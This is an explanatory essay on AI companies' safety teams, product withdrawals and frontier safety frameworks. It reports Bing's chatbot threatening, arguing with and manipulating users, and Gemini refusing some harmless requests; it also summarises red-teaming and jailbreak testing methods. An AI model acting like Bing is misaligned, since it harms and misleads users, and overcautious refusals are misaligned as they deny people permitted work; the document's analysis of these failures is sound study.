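The review also found progress. In the earlier studies, developers tended to discover bias by chance or after a public complaint. From about 2023, more companies had specialist engineers and policy analysts, internal review boards, and regular procedures for fairness testing. Some employees had performance targets that included documenting model tests, so they no longer had to do it in their spare time.

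Deng and colleagues counted studies rather than companies, and most of those studies were interviews, so the figures don't show how many firms improved. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them unusual access to the subject but also means their employer has an interest in it. The two findings are compatible, because a company can give more people proper jobs in responsible AI and still let a product manager overrule them.

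### The cuts

Between 2020 and 2024, five companies lost well-known safety or ethics staff, and their explanations were quite different.

| Date | Company | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google | Timnit Gebru, co-leader of the Ethical AI team, lost her job | Gebru had offered to resign, and a disputed paper fell short of Google's standards |
| November 2022 | Twitter | The company laid off almost all of its machine learning ethics team | Twitter was losing money |
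| March 2023 | Microsoft | The company laid off the rest of its ethics and society team | Responsible AI work continued in other teams |
| November 2023 | Meta | The company broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff | They would be closer to product development |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | The company dissolved its Superalignment team after both leaders resigned | The work would become part of wider research |

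Gebru's dispute with Google was over who controls research. Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, also co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their biased training data and the energy they use. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google couldn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru maintains that Google fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, alleging that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

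Google kept funding ethics research, and in 2021 it announced plans to double its staff in the field to about 200. More people worked on the subject, but they had seen two leaders leave after a dispute over research that criticised an important technology. Many of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru, a Black woman, as evidence that people from marginalised groups take a risk when they speak up. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the disputed paper with Gebru, and Alex Hanna, a former member of the team, later argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms like these.

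Twitter's team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, produced a good example of applied safety work in 2021. It found that the company's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using the software. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and a week later laid off about half the company, including this team, saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Cuts that large are weak evidence of how a healthy company values ethics, although Musk evidently didn't consider the team essential.

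The Microsoft case is more informative because the company was profitable and enthusiastic about AI. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. According to the technology newsletter *Platformer*, an executive told the team during the reorganisation that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly.

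Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules and reviews sensitive uses. Two months after the layoffs, it said that nearly 350 people in the company worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. Microsoft may have been spending more on the subject overall, but it lost a group that worked on a product's design before the reviewers saw it. Gabriel, one of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, thought that much of the friction with product teams would disappear if ethics staff got involved earlier.

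Meta's cut looks the mildest, since most of the staff kept their jobs and moved to the group that built generative AI products. Specialists there report to someone whose success depends on shipping the product, and Ali and colleagues found that when ethics concerns conflicted with a launch, companies usually put the launch first. Still, specialists who sit with the engineers may well catch more problems than they would in a separate office. Meta had also disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team in 2022.

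Ahmed and Jia see the cuts of 2023 as a sign that companies regarded ethics teams as costly and of little commercial value. That explanation fits Twitter best. Microsoft and Meta seem to have valued the teams' skills but not the need for a separate team.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to reach its goal. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point. This was an unusually concrete commitment, because experiments on large models need a lot of chips, and chips in use for safety research can't train or run products.

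OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023, not 20% of whatever it bought later. If, to use invented numbers, it had secured 100,000 chips by then and 400,000 a year later, the team's share would be 20,000, or 5% of the new total. OpenAI also spread the commitment over four years without giving a timetable, so it could provide very little in the first year and still say that the rest was coming. Its wording also softened between July, when it said it was "dedicating" the computing power, and October, when it told the British government's summit that it planned to do so.

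Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team that week, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that its share of computing power had never come close to 20%. OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute this. The loose wording of OpenAI's pledge makes a breach hard to prove, but both accounts suggest that the team wasn't getting the computing power its leaders thought they had been promised.

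The team probably closed for other reasons besides a shortage of computing power. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, so the team had lost much of its influence with management before it closed. Even when the senior person is a co-founder, a team whose standing depends on one such person is fragile, as Ali and colleagues describe at product companies.

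OpenAI kept working on alignment. In September 2024 it was advertising for a *Research Engineer, Alignment* to join a team meant to keep AI systems "consistently aligned with human values" as they grow more capable. The following month it broke up another group, AGI Readiness, which had advised it on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for very capable AI. Leike had already moved to Anthropic to continue his alignment research.

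The OpenAI case resembles Microsoft's more than either resembles Google's. Both companies were hurrying to release products when they dissolved a separate safety team, and both said that others would carry on the work. The teams were cut despite their different concerns, which were stereotypes and artists' livelihoods at Microsoft and superintelligence at OpenAI.

Product development explains the cuts at Microsoft and Meta, and probably part of what happened at OpenAI, better than the argument that work on catastrophic risks takes resources from work on present harms. If that argument explained the cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, the money or staff would probably have gone to teams working on catastrophic risks. Instead, Meta's staff went mainly to generative AI products, Microsoft was under pressure to release OpenAI's models, and Twitter was trying to save money. Five famous cases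 can't rule out quieter transfers, however, and newspapers report the closure of a team far more often than the hiring of ten more reviewers.

### Teams in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic still hire people specifically to prevent catastrophe. In June 2026, OpenAI was looking for a researcher to study misalignment, build tests designed to make its systems fail, and "concretely reduce existential AI risk". The researcher would also work with engineers and lawyers to use the results in product safeguards. OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was hiring engineers for alignment research on "powerful future systems", though it also asked them to care about making AI helpful, honest and harmless, the three aims it had set for its chatbot in 2021.

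Amazon's advertisements have changed more. When the Alexa team that handles sensitive content advertised for a scientist in about April 2025, it was part of a privacy group and said its purpose was to preserve customers' "experience and trust" (Amazon's *Applied Scientist, Alexa Sensitive Content Intelligence (ASCI)*). In a version online in June 2026, Amazon describes the work as building "AI safety systems" that protect millions of Alexa customers. The newer advertisement deals more with large language models, but the aim is still to keep a product's answers from harming its users.

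Another advertisement, from July 2026, is for a scientist in responsible AI and includes recruitment text from Amazon's security organisation. It lists ten areas, up from seven in the AWS advertisement of 2024, including controllability, which concerns frontier labs as well as product teams. Amazon wants the scientist to "unblock" uses of the technology, including AI agents, by solving open problems in responsible AI. A frontier lab might hire someone with the same skills to find out whether an agent is too dangerous to release.

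## How the difference affected releases and company policy

Between November 2022 and February 2024, Meta, Microsoft and Google each had to withdraw or restrict an AI product within weeks of launching it. All three had tested their products for safety first, so the failures show which risks each company had looked for and which it had missed.

### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. The company had trained it on about 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Visitors to a public website could ask it for a literature review or an encyclopedia article.

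Meta's researchers had tested the model for stereotypes and toxicity and found it less biased and less toxic than earlier models. The website also had a content filter. Willie Agnew, a researcher at the University of Washington, found that the filter rejected requests about "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", all subjects of academic research.

Users soon found that Galactica would write a confident article about the history of bears in space and attribute invented papers to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, called it dangerous because its errors sounded authoritative. The website warned that language models can hallucinate, but a warning there is not much help to a reader who sees the text elsewhere.

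Meta took Galactica's website down after three days and left the model available for researchers to download. This makes sense under the product-harm view, because the website carried Meta's name and anyone could use it. Under the catastrophic-risk view, the download would be the bigger concern, since a company can't recall a copy. Nobody seriously thought Galactica could cause a catastrophe, though, so Meta didn't have to choose between the two views.

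Less than two weeks after Meta took down Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references, and kept it online. The products differed in that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback and didn't present it as a scientific authority. But fear of bad publicity probably explains why Meta withdrew Galactica so quickly better than Meta's definition of safety does. Meta had been through years of scandals over misinformation, and OpenAI had much less of a reputation to lose.

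### Bing: bad manners or misalignment

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. It ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the two companies had begun red teaming the model together in late summer 2022. They tested it without safeguards to see what harmful answers and misuse were possible. Microsoft then ran several more rounds of red teaming on the chatbot itself and measured three main problems: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), harmful content and statements that the search results didn't support.

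The measurements of harmful content grew out of work on fairness. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, Wallach, who led this research for Bing, explains that her team had spent eight months developing a way to measure stereotyping and demeaning output. For Bing, the team extended it to conversations and to other harmful content:

1. Experts wrote templates for harmful requests, such as a question about how to persuade one's sister that dating a person from some group is sinful. They filled in the blanks from word lists, so that each version targeted a particular harm and group.
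2. A second AI system played the user and held conversations with Bing based on the templates.
3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations, following guidelines that the team had revised until its labels mostly agreed with those of human experts.

This was a considerable advance on Amazon's approach for the Alexa Prize, which scored one reply at a time. But Microsoft and Wallach give examples of users asking for something harmful, and much of what went wrong in February did not start with such a request. When one user asked where a film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, argued, and wrote, "You have not been a good user". It told another user, who had published its hidden instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming you". In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, it said it loved him and claimed that he was unhappily married.

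Microsoft treated Bing's poor responses in long sessions mainly as a problem of tone. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, the company reported that 71% of users' ratings of its AI-powered answers were positive. It acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could give responses that weren't helpful or "in line with our designed tone". It thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It said most people wouldn't run into the problem. Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns and let users choose a precise, balanced or creative style.

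Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, collected many of the same conversations in a forum post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He wondered whether a larger model had produced them, and whether such failures become harder to remove as models grow more capable. He called this the "scary hypothesis" but didn't claim to know it was true. He also couldn't be sure every screenshot was genuine.

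| | Microsoft's account | Hubinger's account |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Long chats produced the wrong tone | The model threatened and argued with users, which fine-tuning should have prevented |
| How serious it was | Rare, and mostly the result of a lot of prompting | Possibly an early sign of what larger models would do |
| What it called for | Shorter chats and a choice of styles | Finding out why the training had failed |

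Microsoft's explanation fits the roughly two-hour conversation with Roose better than it fits the one about the film, which began with an ordinary question. The evidence also counts against the simplest form of the scary hypothesis, that size alone produced the hostility. The more thoroughly trained GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 rarely behaved this way, so ordinary training seems to have removed most of the hostility.

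The conversations are also weak evidence of misalignment in the strict sense, because a chatbot that writes threats isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. It may have been imitating a character from its training text, which is similar to how OpenAI's researchers later explained emergent misalignment. Hubinger's question was still the better one, because the six-turn limit kept most users from encountering the behaviour but didn't explain it. In February 2023, nobody outside the two companies could say why one chatbot threatened people and ChatGPT didn't.

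### The warnings before Bing's launch

Microsoft had some warning. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have had disturbing conversations with the chatbot months before Roose did. But Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote on Twitter that the company had run the chatbot in several markets for a year without a complaint of this type. Either the complaints didn't reach the people who needed them, or nobody had classed them as a safety problem. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft hadn't at first disclosed the test in India, although transparency was one of its principles.

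OpenAI had also raised concerns about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The warning was largely about inaccurate and bizarre answers, which any applied team would recognise as a product fault, so the two companies could agree that the chatbot wasn't ready even if they disagreed about superintelligence.

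Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the Deployment Safety Board it had set up with OpenAI in 2021 had reviewed GPT-4. However, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Indian users in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed the model after the Indian test and before the wider release. A review is much less useful once the first users have tried the product, whichever kind of harm it covers.

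### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. It had tuned the system to avoid known faults of image generators, such as producing violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, a footballer or someone walking a dog. Without such tuning, image generators tend to show nearly all doctors as men and nearly all chief executives as white.

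On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and got some who were Black or Asian. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google restored the feature for some paying users in late August, with a newer model and further testing.

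Kearns had run into the same difficulty with pronouns, where the right answer depends on the context. Google had a reasonable fairness goal but applied it where it made no sense. The inaccurate results offended many people and brought Google very bad publicity, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called them "completely unacceptable". Two aims of the product-harm view conflicted here, because a remedy for stereotypes harmed the brand.

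Google kept the feature off for about six months. None of the three companies withdrew or restricted its product because it feared mass harm. The clearest cases of a company changing a release because of catastrophic risk came later, with the restrictions on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and on Astra in 2026.

### Two sets of promises

Governments began to combine the two meanings of safety in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team new models for bias and discrimination, hacking ability, the capacity to copy themselves, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They also promised to publish reports on their models' limitations, including effects on fairness, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

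Amazon agreed to test its models for weapons risks, and Anthropic agreed to test its models for discrimination. But most of the promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the best already available, so a company whose models were slightly behind could keep its promises without running any of these tests.

The commitments did affect plans at Microsoft. In its submission to the UK's summit that autumn, Microsoft said it was arranging for outside experts to red-team any highly capable models it trained itself, including for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks, as it had promised in July. Amazon's statement for the same summit covered model evaluation, security, privacy, bias and societal risks, according to a machine-written summary in the *AI Safety Summit* entry of AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

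President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "safety" more broadly still. Wang notes that the term covered issues from civil rights and workplace disruption to biosecurity. At the UK summit a few days later, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether, when an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake pictures, that isn't "existential for her".

The next round of promises covered a narrower subject and specified actions more clearly. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which such risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't. The signatories included Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung, and four more companies joined later.

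### The frameworks of 2025

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all published their frameworks that month without rewriting their existing principles. Amazon cites the Seoul commitments on the first page of its framework, which it describes as a complement to its work on the eight headings of responsible AI. Microsoft kept its 2022 standard, which limits differences between groups of users. In 2021 Meta had announced five "pillars" of responsible AI, including fairness and inclusion, and robustness and safety. Its new framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

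METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each contained. None of the twelve came from IBM or Samsung. IBM's absence is a little surprising because its explainer on AI safety mentions existential risk.

| Company | Risks covered | Elements present (of 9) | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | 9 | None |
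| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | 9 | None |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks; weapons; persuasion; unlawful discrimination at scale | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; testing for a model's full abilities; a testing schedule |
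| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code | 4 | The same four as NVIDIA, and conditions for halting development |

Microsoft and Meta now had, on paper, everything that OpenAI and Anthropic had, but the details matter more than the count. Meta sets its highest threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. Read strictly, this wording might leave a dangerous model below the threshold if a rival's model already offered the same help.

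The chipmaker NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, are the only two of the twelve companies to cover discrimination. According to Silva and Oduro, NVIDIA requires a review by an AI ethics committee when there is a risk of unlawful discrimination at scale. Cohere also covers harm that occurs when nobody is trying to misuse the model. This suits a company whose customers might use its models to sort job applications.

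But these two frameworks are among the three without capability thresholds. No company in METR's comparison both expresses concern about discrimination and has the full set of thresholds and stopping rules.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the companies much less favorably than METR's counts might suggest. It scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Cohere scored low partly because the criteria are about catastrophic risks and Cohere wrote mostly about other things, and partly because it lacked stopping rules.

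Vague wording was a common reason for low scores. Many of the companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", so an outsider can't tell whether they have kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

### What Amazon tested

The best public evidence of a change in practice comes from Amazon. Its framework requires the company to test each new frontier model before release. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders make a "go/no-go decision". This is clearer about who can stop a release than anything in Amazon's earlier documents, although the head of model development runs the group that built the model.

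*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results in July 2025, more than two months after Amazon put the model on sale. It concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. However, when Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, asked the model 120 questions about biology, the model directly answered 44 of those that experts had marked as questions it should definitely not answer. That was 61% of the group, which implies the group had about 72 questions.

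The experts scored the direct answers at 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. That is compatible with Amazon's decision, because the threshold requires a model to take a non-expert all the way to a working weapon. But an applied team would normally fail a chatbot on safety if it answered 61% of the requests it should refuse, whereas Amazon tested for ability and passed the model despite its poor refusals.

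Some of the hacking tests had the reverse problem. In its framework, Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations", which should measure everything a model can do. But in one exercise, Amazon's content filters blocked Nova Premier before it could write the final attack, and Krishna and colleagues counted this towards the model's safety. The result shows that the filters worked, but not whether the model could have finished the attack if someone had got round them. METR, which reviewed the research tests for Amazon, noticed that filters were running in some of those too, and recommended repeating them with the safeguards off. For this reason, OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. Amazon had adopted the frontier labs' list of dangers but was still partly testing the way an applied team does, with the whole product in place.

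The second report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), was stronger. Nemesys ran a study for it with nearly 800 people. Nemesys judged the model below the overall threshold for weapons but found that it gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon improved its filters and added monitoring for those topics.

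Amazon's is the clearest documented case of an applied company changing a product because of a test for catastrophic misuse. Amazon doesn't report how much the model affected participants' results. The size of the effect matters because the study covered four kinds of weapon, and dividing participants among them makes each estimate less precise. In a hypothetical study, 800 people are split equally among the four kinds, and half of each group gets the model. If 20% succeed without the model and 28% with it, the margin of error on that 8-point difference is about 12 points for a single kind of weapon. It would be about 6 points if all 800 people worked on the same kind.

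The model also scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, compared with an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. Its hacking improved only a little. The reported gain was 7.5%, which would be three more of the 40 challenges if it means percentage points.

Amazon didn't report delaying either model. It cut back Nova Premier and several other models in July 2026 to concentrate on a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

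Microsoft's practice changed too, mostly in ways that would have helped with Bing. Its *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a new central process for evaluating and approving generative AI releases. By the time of the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, this kind of review covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI service and every release of its own Phi models.

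### Definitions and other causes

Competition explains the timing of Bing's launch better than any definition of safety does. ChatGPT had been out for ten weeks, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. A company with the same rival and OpenAI's view of safety might well have launched then too, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT quickly.

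The Seoul deadline is the most likely reason three applied companies published frameworks in the same month. Microsoft is a partial exception, because it agreed with OpenAI on thresholds for review in 2021, well before any government asked.

Law matters more now than it did from 2019 to 2024. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, and the European Union's code of practice also relies on such frameworks. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely. Law can also affect releases when safety is not in dispute. In 2024, Meta withheld some Llama models from the European Union because it found the rules there unpredictable.

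The tests would have changed anyway as models became more capable. The Alexa Prize bots of 2018 couldn't have helped anyone make a weapon, so Amazon's researchers had no reason to check. By 2025, Amazon's models could fix errors in laboratory procedures. An applied team that defined safety as the absence of product defects could count helping a customer kill many people as a defect. It could therefore start testing for weapons risks without changing its definition.

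Once other factors are accounted for, definitions mainly explain how the companies classified problems. Microsoft described threats to users as a matter of tone. Amazon counted a filter's success as evidence about a model's abilities. Nearly all the companies left discrimination out of the documents that can be used to stop a release, although the White House commitments had listed it alongside weapons. Competition and capability don't explain that omission. The Seoul commitments partly explain it because they covered only severe risks, but companies were free to add other risks, as NVIDIA and Cohere did.

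### New names and new deadlines

In 2025 two governments separated the meanings again. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

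The British and American AI institutes both dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing for the severe risks that frontier labs worry about. In 2023, companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for both bias and weapons risks. Their government partners were now interested mainly in weapons and hacking.

The latest American promises are about how companies organise their safety work. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft were not among the companies named. The deadline is for carrying out a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

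Most of these companies already have people who work on safety, so the auditors are the more important addition. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Until then, auditors will have to ask the companies paying them whether safety teams should be checking for nerve agents, prejudice against dialects or harm to teenagers.
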